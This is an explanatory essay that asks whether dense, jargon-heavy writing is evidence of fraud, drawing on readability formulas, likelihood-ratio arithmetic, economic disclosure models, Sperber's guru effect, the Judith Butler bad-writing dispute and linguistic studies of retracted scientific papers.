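# Whether dense, jargon-heavy language is a sign of fraud, and how to judge claims that are hard to follow

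## The claim, and the words needed to test it

Many people treat obscure language as a sign of fraud when they judge experts, sellers, scientific papers and company reports. They reason that someone with a sound claim has every reason to make it clear, so someone who leaves it unclear probably has something to hide. They apply this rule of thumb to long sentences, abstract nouns and, above all, jargon, meaning specialist words that outsiders do not know. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and accounting have tested parts of the rule, mostly by comparing the writing of known frauds with honest writing and by running experiments on speakers and listeners.

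The rule has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, obscure language is enough for a listener to conclude that the speaker is a deceiver. In the weak form, it raises the odds of fraud somewhat, so the listener should be a bit more careful. It is easy to argue for the weak form and then act on the strong one, which requires evidence hundreds of times stronger.

### The incomprehensibility bluff

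*The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a clear modern statement of the suspicion. It starts with a listener who cannot follow a speaker, and who often cannot tell whether the speaker knows far more or is talking nonsense. Anyone with a little self-knowledge accepts that many people are cleverer than they are, and that even more know some specialist field better, so the first explanation is never absurd.

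Listeners who can't judge the content rely on social cues: the speaker's education, class, qualifications and position, how confident they sound, and how quickly they answer questions. Readers take similar cues from sophisticated language and complicated argument. A speaker can therefore bluff by being unintelligible on purpose, so that the audience credits them with a superior mind. The essayist finds it perverse that confidence and status may persuade more as the speaker makes less sense.

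Politeness helps bluffers avoid being challenged. Saying "I don't understand" means admitting ignorance, possibly in front of other people. Telling someone that their theory makes no sense is ruder than disagreeing with it, because disagreement at least treats the theory as worth answering. The essayist thinks well-meaning people feel this inhibition most. So each listener keeps quiet, notices that everyone else is quiet too, and concludes that the others have understood. Written objections work little better, because a critic has nothing definite to refute in a theory with no definite content, and its author can always reply that the critic has misread it.

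The speaker may be fooled too. People who cannot follow their own words can conclude that they are talking nonsense or that their insight is too deep even for them to grasp, and the second conclusion is much more pleasant. The essayist suspects that many people who seem to be bluffing sincerely believe they are brilliant. One commenter replied that "bluff" is then the wrong word. The point is small, but it matters to anyone who hopes to catch deceivers by their style, because speakers who believe what they are saying have nothing to conceal.

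The essay gives five warning signs: special terms where ordinary words would do, unwillingness to explain or simplify, attacks on people who admit they are lost, no independent evidence that the speaker knows the field, and great confidence in a field where little is certain. Only the first is about wording; the rest are about conduct and credentials. The essayist also grants that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, will probably baffle a layman for good reason. So even this version of the suspicion is much weaker than the strong rule. The essay is also weak evidence that the bluff is widespread, because the essayist offers no count, only a "sense" drawn partly from studying academic philosophy.

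### Why a listener may fail to understand

Several commenters complained that the essay opened with too few possibilities, and its author reworded the opening. A fuller list has six:

- The matter is hard, and no easy account of it exists.
- The listener lacks the background. The speaker may be perfectly clear to the people they usually talk to.
- The speaker explains badly. They know the subject but misjudge what the audience knows.
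- The speaker is confused and has not noticed.
- The speaker is bluffing, that is, speaking so as to seem to have knowledge they lack.
- The speaker is committing fraud, and the unclear language helps to cover invented data or false accounts. Researchers call this obfuscation: making a message harder to understand than its content requires, in order to hide something.

Several of these can apply at once. Most readers would struggle to follow a fraudulent cell biology paper even if every measurement in it were real, because the subject is technical.

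One commenter described frantically translating technical words for non-technical colleagues and sometimes getting it wrong. This commenter held that bluffing is "a small minority of such cases" and that nobody should assume it just because a speaker uses difficult language or explains something poorly. The commenter also doubted that bluffing works when experts are in the room, since they will take a baffling explanation for a botched one. Another commenter thought software was a special case, because programmers expect incomprehensible things to be wrong. These are impressions too, and nobody in the exchange had counted cases. But the commenters were at least arguing about the right quantity, which is how common each explanation is before anyone considers the speaker's style.

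### Fraud, lying, bullshit and confusion

People often cite evidence about one kind of bad speech as if it applied to another. For instance, a study of whether audiences admire empty phrases is only indirect evidence of whether a scientist made up data.

Fraud is deliberate deception about facts for gain. Lying is broader, because a liar says what he believes is false in order to deceive, but need not profit from it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) argues in *On bullshit* that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to care about the truth, because he must think he knows it to lead anyone away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may be true. Frankfurt discusses a Fourth of July orator (under the politer name of humbug) who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think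 of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to mislead anyone about American history.

Frankfurt places bullshit nearer to bluffing than to lying, and he thinks it unavoidable whenever circumstances make people talk about things they do not know. This description fits the bluffer in the LessWrong essay quite well, although Frankfurt's bullshitter may be easy to understand, as the orator is.

Frankfurt's definition makes it hard to detect bullshit by counting words, because it concerns the speaker's state of mind. The same sentence can be bullshit from one person and an honest report from another. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is wrong only in how it was made. A text can therefore offer only clues, and the clues to lying may differ from the clues to bullshit. On Frankfurt's account, a liar inserts a particular falsehood among truths that it has to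 fit, whereas a bullshitter is free to make up the context as well. A scientist who invents one set of measurements and describes everything else correctly is a liar in this sense, and it is not obvious why his prose should be unclear.

Experimental psychologists use the word "bullshit" in a slightly wider sense, for talk meant to impress, from someone who doesn't care whether it is true or even means anything. Someone who is honestly confused isn't bullshitting, because he is trying to get things right and failing. A bluffer who has fooled himself falls somewhere between confusion and bullshit, and probably no definition will sort every such case.

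### Measuring hard language

To test the rule on thousands of texts, researchers need a number for how hard a text is. The usual one is a readability score, which a formula computes from sentence length and word length. Rudolf Flesch published the Reading Ease score in 1948. A high score means an easy text:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The Fog Index, which the American businessman Robert Gunning devised in 1952, runs the other way. It estimates the years of schooling that a reader needs to understand the text on a first reading:

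Fog = 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (complex words ÷ words)]

A "complex" word is any word, other than a proper name, with three or more syllables, not counting endings such as *-ed* and *-ing*. Here are both formulas applied to three sentences.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Complex words | Flesch | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm lost money last year because people bought less from it. | 12 | 15 | 0 | 89 | 4.8 |
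| The deficit in the annual accounts is attributable to a contraction in demand for company products. | 16 | 31 | 5 | 27 | 18.9 |
| A sheaf is flat if each stalk is flat. | 9 | 9 | 0 | 113 | 3.6 |

The sentence about the firm and the one about the deficit report the same event, and here the formulas agree with common sense about which is harder to read. The plain version has a Flesch score of 206.835 − 12.18 − 105.75, or about 89, which is easy reading for a child of eleven or twelve. The dense version scores 27, which is in the range for university graduates, and its Fog score corresponds to almost nineteen years of schooling.

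The sentence about sheaves comes from algebraic geometry, and a reader needs university mathematics to understand any of it. Both formulas still rate it the easiest of the three because every word has one syllable. Neither formula takes meaning into account. The plain sentence still scores 89 with its words in reverse order, and nonsense in short words would also be rated easy to read.

The opposite error, marking a clear text as hard, is more common in practice. Florida has made the Flesch score part of its insurance law: under the Florida Statutes' section *Readable language in insurance policies* (2018), a policy generally needs a score of at least 45. But the count leaves out medical terminology and any word that the policy itself defines, so an insurer does not lose points for naming a disease. The bare formula makes no such allowance. In the annual reports that American companies file,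 as Loughran and McDonald (2014) found in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, ordinary business words dominate the "complex" ones, with *company*, *operations* and *management* among the frequent examples. No investor stumbles over those. (One of the five complex words in the sentence about the deficit is *company*.)

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. The correlation with readers' ratings was 0.29 for Flesch and 0.21 for Fog, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the two measures rise together perfectly. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The disease has a long name, and the formulas don't take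 into account the explanation that followed it, "a very serious lung disease". Language models' ratings of the same summaries matched readers' ratings more closely, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56.

Ratings are opinions, though, and eye movements may be better evidence of how hard a text is to read. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles, with each paragraph in either its original or a simplified version. They checked whether the change in a paragraph's readability score predicted how much easier it became to read. The formulas mostly did poorly, as did commercial systems and large language models. Most of the formulas appeared to do better when the researchers compared different texts instead of two versions of the same text,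 which suggests that the scores partly reflect topic, independent of style. This can mislead a study of fraud, because fraudulent papers that happen to deal with harder subjects will score as less readable for a reason unrelated to fraud.

Many text studies also measure jargon directly, by counting words missing from a dictionary of common words. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) gives such counts some support. It tested readability measures against human judgments in five collections of texts, and a simple count of difficult words ranked higher on average than any of the famous formulas. Wording was the reason people gave most often for their judgments, but they also mentioned examples, analogies and the stage of schooling at which a topic usually comes up, none of which a word count captures. A word count also cannot distinguish a term the subject needs from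 one the writer put in for show.

### How far a sign should move a listener

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 scientific papers are fraudulent. This 2% is the base rate, the probability that a paper is fraudulent before we know anything else about it. Suppose also that 60% of the fraudulent papers and 40% of the honest ones are obscure. If we treat obscurity as a sign of fraud, the hit rate is the share of fraudulent papers correctly flagged, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest papers wrongly flagged, or 40%.

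Of the 404 obscure papers, 12 are fraudulent, so learning that a paper is obscure raises the chance that it is fraudulent from 2% to 3%. A clear paper is slightly reassuring, because only 8 of the 596 clear ones, or 1.3%, are fraudulent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 1.5, and it is the number by which the reader should multiply the odds:

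odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of fraud start at 1 to 49 and become 1.5 to 49, which is again 3%. A ratio of 1 would mean the sign carries no information. Radiopaedia's *Likelihood ratios*, a page in an online radiology reference, gives a ratio above 10 as the general rule for a medical test that reliably separates the sick from the well. A cancer test that flags 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy has a ratio of 4.5. A sign of fraud with that ratio would raise the reader's 2% to about 8%, and a ratio of 10 would raise it to 17%.

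The weak form of the rule is true as soon as the ratio exceeds 1. The strong form needs a much higher ratio, about 930 for a reader who starts with a 2% chance of fraud and wants to be 95% sure from style alone. Even if every fraud wrote obscurely, at most one honest author in 930 could do the same. A higher base rate lowers the ratio needed, which may justify the commenter's distrust of baffling software. If half of all claims about software are bad, a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance that a baffling one is bad to 60%.

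Studies seldom report hit rates. More often they report how much higher fraudulent texts score than honest ones on average, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores in both groups follow bell-shaped curves of the same width and d is 0.2, a cut-off halfway between the averages flags 54% of fraudulent texts and 46% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.17, which raises the reader's probability of fraud from 2% to 2.3%. A stricter cut-off that flags only the most obscure 5% of honest texts raises the ratio to about 1.5 but misses 93% of fraudulent texts.

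A researcher with 400 texts in each group would still detect a gap of that size about four times in five, and could truthfully report that frauds write less clearly on average than honest people. But the gap would be useless for judging a single text. For a halfway cut-off to reach the medical standard of 10, d would have to be about 2.7, more than three times the value conventionally called large. The ratio needed also depends on what the listener plans to do. A ratio of 1.5 might justify spending ten minutes checking the footnotes, but not making an accusation.

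## Why a deceiver might write obscurely, and why an honest person might

Obscure writing is evidence of fraud only if frauds write obscurely more often than honest people do. Economists and philosophers have given good reasons to expect this, and about equally good reasons to doubt it. Most of the economists' work is about sellers and company managers who hide bad news. Hiding a loss isn't the same as inventing a profit, so applying this work to fraud requires some care.

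### Obscurity makes checking expensive

A deceiver can gain from obscurity because checking takes time. Suppose a buyer thinks an investment offer has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and would lose $1,000 if it were. The expected loss from ignoring the risk is $20. If reading the documents would expose any fraud and takes an hour, which the buyer values at $15, it makes sense to read them. If the seller writes so densely that reading takes four hours, it uses $60 worth of the buyer's time, and a sensible buyer who wants the investment takes the risk instead, even though the seller hasn't misled anyone about the odds.

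The accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield applied this idea to share prices in *The "Incomplete Revelation Hypothesis" and Financial Reporting* (2002). The better-known efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all public information. Bloomfield argues instead that the more it costs to extract a fact from public data, the less completely prices reflect it. This follows even from models in which investors are rational but have to pay for their analysis. A manager who must publish a loss can therefore soften its effect on the share price by putting it where readers need hours to find it. A manager with a profit to report has reason to make it easy to find, since a buried profit would raise the share price less.

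### The unraveling argument

If listeners notice that people with good news speak plainly, they can take obscurity as a sign of bad news. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, about sellers who may withhold information but cannot lie. The same reasoning applies to obscurity as to silence.

In a hypothetical used-car market, equal numbers of dealers have cars worth $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000. Buyers know this but can't tell the cars apart. A dealer can describe a car plainly, so that buyers learn its value, or so obscurely that they learn nothing. Plain descriptions are always true, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

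| Cars that dealers describe obscurely | What buyers pay for one | Dealers who would gain by speaking plainly |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000 | $6,000 | Those with $9,000 cars |
| $6,000 and $3,000 | $4,500 | Those with $6,000 cars |
| $3,000 only | $3,000 | None |

The strong form of the rule is true in this market, because once the better dealers have described their cars clearly, buyers can infer that an obscurely described car is one of the worst.

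This argument depends heavily on plain descriptions being true. They are when the law or an easy inspection keeps a seller from lying. But a fraud can say plainly that the $3,000 car is worth $9,000. So the argument applies to people who hide the truth, but much less to people who lie outright.

It also assumes that every dealer can describe a car plainly. Suppose half the dealers in each group can't, because the car is unusual or because they explain things badly. All the dealers with $3,000 cars are now obscure, half by necessity and half by choice, along with half of the other dealers. Buyers pay $5,250 for an obscurely described car. A dealer with a $6,000 car still prefers to be plain if he can, while a dealer with a $3,000 car gains by being obscure. Obscurity now occurs with 100% of the bad cars and 50% of the others, so the likelihood ratio has dropped to 2.

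In this market the ratio is always 1 divided by the share of good sellers who cannot write plainly. If a tenth of them cannot, the ratio is 10, which would be high enough to be useful in medical diagnosis. If nine-tenths cannot, it is about 1.1. So the same rule might work well on used-car advertisements but be nearly useless in algebraic geometry, where hardly anyone can write plainly for an outsider.

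*When competence hurts* (Franaszek, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the matter may be complex and the listener's ability is uncertain. In this model, noisy messages do not necessarily indicate bad news. A smarter listener can also end up knowing less than a slightly less competent one, because how precisely the speaker communicates depends partly on who is listening.

Unraveling also requires buyers to correctly infer what an obscure description means, and economists have since run laboratory games to see whether people do. If some buyers don't and keep paying $6,000 for any obscurely described car, the dealers with the worst cars make money, but wary buyers can still tell that an obscure description suggests a bad car.

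Buyers who admire obscurity do more damage. In the earlier market, where every dealer can write plainly, suppose two buyers in three will pay $9,000 for any car whose description they can't follow, because they assume it must be very advanced. A dealer who writes obscurely can now expect at least $7,000 on average. Dealers with $6,000 cars therefore start writing obscurely too, and the wary buyer can no longer pick out the worst cars by their descriptions.

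Some models with less generous assumptions still end in full disclosure. In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2026), the speaker gathers information in secret and can misreport it only to a limited extent. A listener who is as sceptical as possible still learns everything the speaker found.

### When good sellers are complicated too

Unlike the dealers with good cars, a company with a promising but highly technical product has something to gain from complexity, because it needs the details to make the product's promise believable.

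Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a manager who has to tell investors some piece of news and can do it in any of these ways:

- a simple statement, which all investors understand but which leaves a lot out;
- a complex and informative one, which only sophisticated investors can follow;
- an obfuscated one, which is complex but contains little of use.

When describing a new technology, for example, the manager might give a rough projection, a full technical account, or a lot of irrelevant technical detail. All investors can see whether a statement is complex, but only sophisticated ones can tell the full account from the irrelevant detail.

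Aghamolla and Smith concentrate on cases where the full account tells the average investor more than the simple statement does. In these cases, managers with very good news give the full account, those with middling news write simply, and those with very bad news obfuscate. A manager whose news is only moderately bad would like to obscure it, but sophisticated investors would recognise the padding and assume the news was very bad, so she writes simply.

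Investors should interpret complexity differently depending on which stable pattern of behaviour the market has settled into. In the pattern that is always possible, simple statements tend to carry moderately bad news, and the share price falls on average after a simple statement and rises after a complex one, which is the opposite of what the popular rule predicts. Another pattern is possible when simple and complex statements are about equally informative, and in that pattern complexity lowers the price on average.

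Aghamolla and Smith also looked at company disclosures from 1994 to 2019 and sorted them into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote more complex reports than those in between, which supports the model. But the group averages on the Fog Index range only from about 19.5 to 19.65, a difference of roughly two months' schooling, which is too small to help someone judge a single report. A company with terrible news may also be reporting it honestly.

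In Perez-Richet and Prady's model (*Complicating to Persuade?*, 2012), a report's complexity is no evidence of the quality of the product it describes. A seller wants a listener to approve a product, which is either good or bad, and chooses how complex a report to send. The listener decides how much effort to spend on understanding the report, forms an impression of the product, and approves or rejects it. Bad sellers can copy any level of complexity that good sellers would choose, and they always do, because a different level would give them away. Good and bad products therefore come with equally complex reports, and the likelihood ratio of complexity is exactly 1.

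How complex sellers make their reports depends on whether the listener leans towards approval or rejection beforehand. Suppose 90% of products are good, and wrongly approving a bad one does the listener three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one. Approving blindly has an expected harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and rejecting blindly has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so this listener leans towards approval. She understands less of a harder report and relies more on her leaning, so she approves on weaker evidence. This can give even a good seller a reason to complicate the report, although complexity also makes the product's merits harder to see, and either effect can be stronger. A listener who leans towards rejection demands stronger evidence when she understands less, so good sellers simplify their reports and bad sellers copy them.

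So a fraud who has to get past a sceptic should write plainly. This result isn't inevitable, because Perez-Richet and Prady consider only the outcomes that suit good sellers best, reasoning that bad sellers have to copy whatever the good ones do. They also assume that imitation takes little effort. That seems about right for writing style, because a person can pick up a field's vocabulary much faster than its knowledge.

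In *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2020) model a designer who chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product, such as a bank creating a financial product for small investors. They too find that complexity is not necessarily a mark of low quality. We can't learn from these models how often real people obfuscate, but they make it hard to argue from logic alone that obscurity must be a bad sign.

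### The guru effect

Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist who knew the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, thinks that readers of philosophy behave much like buyers who pay extra for what they cannot understand. He set out the idea in *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), published in English as *The Guru Effect*.

Sperber begins with ordinary conversation, in which people expect what they're told to be worth the effort of understanding. "The train leaves at 5:16" is better than "the train leaves 22 minutes after 4:54" because it gives the same information and is easier to understand. When a speaker makes us work harder than usual, we look for a reason. If we have no particular respect for the speaker, we decide the remark isn't worth the trouble and stop listening, but if we trust the speaker, we assume the extra effort will bring extra meaning.

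This is often a sensible assumption. Sperber describes a girl, Lucy, whose teacher says that cucumbers are 95% water. Lucy can't see how a solid thing could be mostly water, but she believes the teacher and keeps puzzling over it. Children like her usually work it out.

Readers never come to understand some writers. They can then conclude either that the author had no good reason to be obscure or that the thought was too deep for plain words. A reader who already admires the author will hardly consider the first explanation. Sperber doesn't object to this, since a good reputation is a reason to read charitably. But the reader is mistaken to then count the passage's supposed depth as new evidence of the author's greatness. Sperber compares this reader to a fortune-teller's client. The fortune-teller says she sees a tall man, a bird and loved ones in pain, and the client is amazed, because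 everyone fell ill after the Christmas dinner and the man who sold them the turkey was very tall.

The effect can grow as more people read an author, because each admirer gives the next reader another reason to trust the author. Sperber argues that admiration may far exceed what anyone has understood. This can happen without anyone lying. He quotes baffling sentences by Heidegger, Sartre, Derrida and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and allows that each may have had an important thought that he could not put more simply.

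Sperber offers a mechanism and some well-chosen examples, but no measurements. Van Elk (2022), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, does report experiments in which people found profound-sounding statements deeper when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. If Sperber is right, obscurity helps people whom the audience already trusts, while a stranger who tries it loses the audience. Perez-Richet and Prady reach much the same result from different premises, because in their model complexity helps only when the listener is already inclined to agree. An eminent professor can therefore get away with far more obscurity than an unknown swindler, which makes obscurity less useful for detecting fraud.

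### Honest obscurity and plain fraud

Experts are often obscure because they have forgotten what it is like not to know their subject. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this "the curse of knowledge" in 1989. In the best-known demonstration, from 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs while others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would get half of the songs right, but listeners got only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and couldn't imagine hearing only the knocks.

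An expert who leaves out a definition is doing much the same thing. The curse of knowledge is a particular problem for the rule that dense language is a sign of fraud, because it affects people who know their subject well. A bluffer who learned a subject last week may remember which parts were confusing, while someone who has worked on it for thirty years doesn't notice that anything needs explaining.

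Specialists also need jargon. The mathematician C. E. Larson (2020), in *How to Respond to Obscure Writing*, gives the example of "Hilbert space", a term that all mathematicians know and can define in more basic words. Roughly, it is a collection of points that can be added together and stretched, with a rule for lengths and angles, and with no gaps for a sequence of points to close in on. A paper that repeated that description forty times would be longer, less exact and harder for its intended readers. Larson therefore separates jargon from obscurity. He calls writing obscure if it uses terms that it doesn't define and that specialists don't share, makes no identifiable claim, or makes a new claim without an argument, so a paper can be full of jargon without being obscure.

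People also write like their colleagues. Students learn a discipline by reading it, and they pick up its writing habits, good and bad, along with its results. Big Think's *Have You Fallen Victim to the Guru Effect?* says that academics often become obscure inadvertently, by using language that outsiders to their field can't understand. Where a whole field writes densely, dense prose shows little about an author except his field.

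A fraud who needs money or votes from many people has to make a promise they can understand. The natural compromise is to state the promise clearly and be vague about how it will come true, for example by offering 2% a month from a "proprietary multi-factor arbitrage strategy". A readability score for a whole brochure written this way might look normal, because it would average the clear and vague parts. If obscurity does help a fraud, it should help most where a sceptical reader would want to check something.

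### Unclarifiable unclarity

These explanations all concern why a text is unclear, but the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), thought it better to ask whether anyone could make it clear. He admired Harry Frankfurt's essay but found that it did not fit the bullshit he met in academic books, whose authors often cared a good deal about the truth. Cohen defined this kind of bullshit by whether the text can be made clear, whatever the author's state of mind.

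A text has "unclarifiable unclarity" if nobody can make it clear without turning it into something else, so that any apparent clarification "isn't recognizable as a version of what is said". A page of algebraic geometry is unclear to most people, but a patient mathematician could explain it, and colleagues would agree the explanation was faithful. With an unclarifiable text, every plain version either loses whatever seemed impressive or is one guess among many.

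Honest people can produce such texts. Cohen cites a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as a perfect specimen and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. Cohen's colleague Michael Otsuka suggested that many academics aim at profundity but can see, when they write clearly, that the result isn't profound. If they write something that nobody can clarify, they can go on believing that it is deep, because nobody can show that it is shallow.

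Cohen also gives a quick test for clarity, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" makes a statement no less plausible, the statement is unclear, because a reader who would accept its opposite just as readily hasn't understood it.

It is a good exercise, but the result depends on the reader's knowledge at least as much as on the text. Most people would find "a sheaf is not flat if each stalk is flat" as plausible as the original sentence about sheaves, while a geometer would reject it at once. The test therefore requires a reader who knows the field, and such a reader needs it less.

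A clear sentence can also fail this test. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is no more plausible than its negation, yet readers can understand it and know what would be different if the number were odd. A better test of an obscure sentence may be to ask what would be different if its negation were true.

Cohen claims only that a text that fails the test is unclear, and he accepts that some unclear texts will pass. The test also misses faults other than unclarity, such as terrible logic or speculation that nobody could ever check. An example of such speculation, which Cohen borrows from the political theorist David Miller, is the claim that people think about sex much more now than they did a hundred years ago. Good poetry was a harder case for him, because it may be impossible to clarify and yet isn't bullshit. He exempts texts that are valuable for what they suggest, and admits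 that some academics get away with a lot because a few of their obscure passages really are suggestive.

Frankfurt replied to Cohen's criticism in a postscript, which a review in the magazine Prospect summarised. He objected that Cohen had declined to define "clear", and asked how unclear a text must be before it is condemned. The objection is fair, although people agree that many explanations are clear even without a definition.

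For someone worried about fraud, a bigger limitation is that Cohen's test detects empty statements, so invented data pass easily. "The drug halved the number of deaths" passes because it is clear and its negation means something quite different, but it may be a lie. Cohen believed that a lot of philosophical obscurity is deliberate, but he advised critics to attack the text and leave the author's motives alone, partly because they can see the text.

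### The dispute over Judith Butler's prose

In 1998 the journal *Philosophy and Literature* gave first prize in its Bad Writing Contest to a sentence by Judith Butler, a philosopher and literary theorist at Berkeley. The sentence is 94 words long and describes how Marxist theorists changed their minds about power. By the Fog formula, a reader would need about 48 years of schooling to follow it. Denis Dutton, who helped to run the contest, accused authors like Butler of bluffing. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that they only "mimic the effects of rigor and profundity".

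The philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticized Judith Butler's obscure style in *The Professor of Parody*, a 1999 essay in The New Republic. She found Butler's ideas hard to work out because Butler alluded to Freud, Foucault and many others without explaining how she read them, and filled whole passages with questions that she didn't answer. Nussbaum thought this style "bullies the reader" into assuming that something important must be going on. She had heard Butler speak clearly in public, so she didn't think the obscurity came from an inability to be clear. When she restated the ideas plainly, she found them thin and mostly familiar from earlier feminists.

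Warren Hedges, a professor of English, is an almost perfect example of the guru effect. He had called Butler probably one of the ten smartest people on the planet. According to *Bad Writing*, an essay in the *Weekly Standard*, when the *Chicago Tribune* asked him to explain the prize-winning sentence, he admitted that it didn't make a lot of sense to him.

Butler responded to the contest in a *New York Times* article, *A 'Bad Writer' Bites Back* (1999), noting that its targets were all left-wing scholars who wrote on subjects such as sexuality, race and capitalism. Butler also argued that difficult language can provoke "new ways of looking at a familiar world", because familiar words tend to carry familiar assumptions. That may be true, but a bluffer could use the same argument to excuse obscure writing.

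The literary critic Jonathan Culler gave a more useful defence in 2003. He read Butler's sentence in the three-page essay it came from and found it not excessively difficult once the reader knew a few key terms. The essay repeats its main points in different words, and Culler reported that his undergraduates quickly learned to handle it. In *We Got the Wrong Gal* (2010), Cathy Birkenstein argued that many of Butler's defenders were as wrong as the critics, because they had accepted the charge of unintelligibility and treated it as a strength. She found that Butler's book *Gender Trouble* has a conventional structure. Butler states what most feminists assume, disagrees, marks the disagreement with words like "rather" and "instead", and keeps returning to it. Birkenstein concedes that the reader can lose track of the argument for a paragraph or two. She also observes that Nussbaum spent more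 than half of her review arguing with specific claims, which suggests that Butler's writing does contain claims a reader can identify.

Larson was not persuaded. He noted that Culler called the sentence easy to explain but never explained it, and that Birkenstein's paraphrase introduced new puzzles such as the "iterability of power". This suggested to him that the sentence was "impenetrably obscure" and not merely technical.

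We can apply Cohen's question directly to the sentence, because several people have tried to clarify it. One plain version is that Marxists used to think the economy shapes society in much the same way everywhere. On a newer view, a dominant group has to keep renewing its power, so its power takes different forms at different times and may be lost. This change made theorists pay attention to time and moved them away from the French Marxist Louis Althusser's picture of society as a single structure.

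Birkenstein's paraphrase contains the same contrast between a fixed and a changing kind of power. So does Sam Kriss's in *What's the point of words?*, an essay that calls the sentence dull and badly written but perfectly understandable. Even Nussbaum's plain version has it. It is hard to call a sentence unclarifiable when its defenders and critics find the same main point in it. Larson could fairly reply that the plain version leaves things out, such as what it means for power relations to be "subject to" convergence.

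Unlike the others, Nussbaum's version sets older Marxists against Althusserians and credits the Althusserians with the view that power varies over time. But Butler describes "a shift from a form of Althusserian theory", so at least one kind of Althusserian belongs on the older side. Either Nussbaum misread Butler's sentence or she took advantage of its grammar, which leaves open whether the newer theory is Althusserian too. A philosophy blog post, *A difficulty is a light* (2005), proposes that difficult writing risks leaving readers without understanding, while bad writing risks making them wrongly believe they have understood. By that standard, Butler's sentence probably deserved its prize, but Dutton's charge of bluffing still doesn't follow.

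## Fraudulent and genuine scientific papers compared

Scientific papers are convenient for studying how often frauds write obscurely. Journals retract papers when they learn that an author invented the data, and the retracted text usually stays online, so researchers can compare it with papers that nobody has accused of fraud.

### One author's real and invented data

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, published invented data for years. Three committees later examined all his publications and established fraud in 55 of them, which made his fraud unusually easy to study. Markowitz and Hancock (2014), in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, compared 24 of the fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones. They used only papers in English with Stapel as first author, because he had often let colleagues write up the data he invented. Both sets therefore come from the same author and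 field.

Stapel wrote more about methods and sounded more certain in his fraudulent papers than in his genuine ones. Words of certainty such as "precise" made up 0.49% of the fraudulent text and 0.34% of the genuine text. He also used more amplifiers ("profoundly") and fewer words that tone a result down ("somewhat"). He used fewer adjectives (9.73% against 10.18%), which Markowitz and Hancock took to mean that he had less detail to report. They point out that the fraudulent papers contained nearly 3,000 fewer adjectives, but those papers were also almost 20,000 words shorter in total. If he had used adjectives as often as in the genuine papers, the fraudulent ones would have contained only about 770 more, or 32 per paper.

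None of these differences amounts to obscure writing. When the same researchers later measured obfuscation in Stapel's papers, the fraudulent ones scored slightly higher, but the difference (a Cohen's d of about 0.13) was small enough to be due to chance.

A statistical rule based on the word categories caught 17 of the 24 fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 7 of the 25 genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The rule was derived only from Stapel's papers, and Markowitz and Hancock warned that it might not work on anyone else's. They also pooled all the words in the fraudulent papers and all the words in the genuine ones before comparing them, so one long paper that kept repeating "procedure" could make a difference look more reliable than it was.

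### The obfuscation index

To find out whether frauds in general have a recognisable style, Markowitz and Hancock (2015), in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, collected 253 papers that journals had retracted for data fraud between 1973 and 2013. Most were biomedical. Each got an honest partner from the same journal, and where possible from the same year and on the same topic. The researchers then gave every paper a score, the obfuscation index, whose ingredients they took from research on company reports:

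obfuscation index = jargon + abstraction + causal words − positive words − Flesch score

They first converted each part to units of its own spread, so that none would dominate. Jargon here means the percentage of a paper's words that are not in the dictionary of LIWC, a program that sorts common English words into categories. A paper counts as abstract if it has few articles, prepositions and quantifiers such as "more". Causal words include "depend", and positive words include "support".

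The fraudulent papers scored higher on the index (d of about 0.44), and all five of its parts differed in the expected direction. Another 62 papers that journals had retracted for reasons such as ethics violations or authorship disputes scored lower than the fraudulent ones. This is evidence that the index doesn't simply pick out papers that get retracted.

It was a poor detector of fraud. A model classified each paper after training on all the others, and it was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 153 of the 253 fraudulent papers (60.5%) and wrongly flagged 117 of the 253 honest ones (46%), so the likelihood ratio was 1.3.

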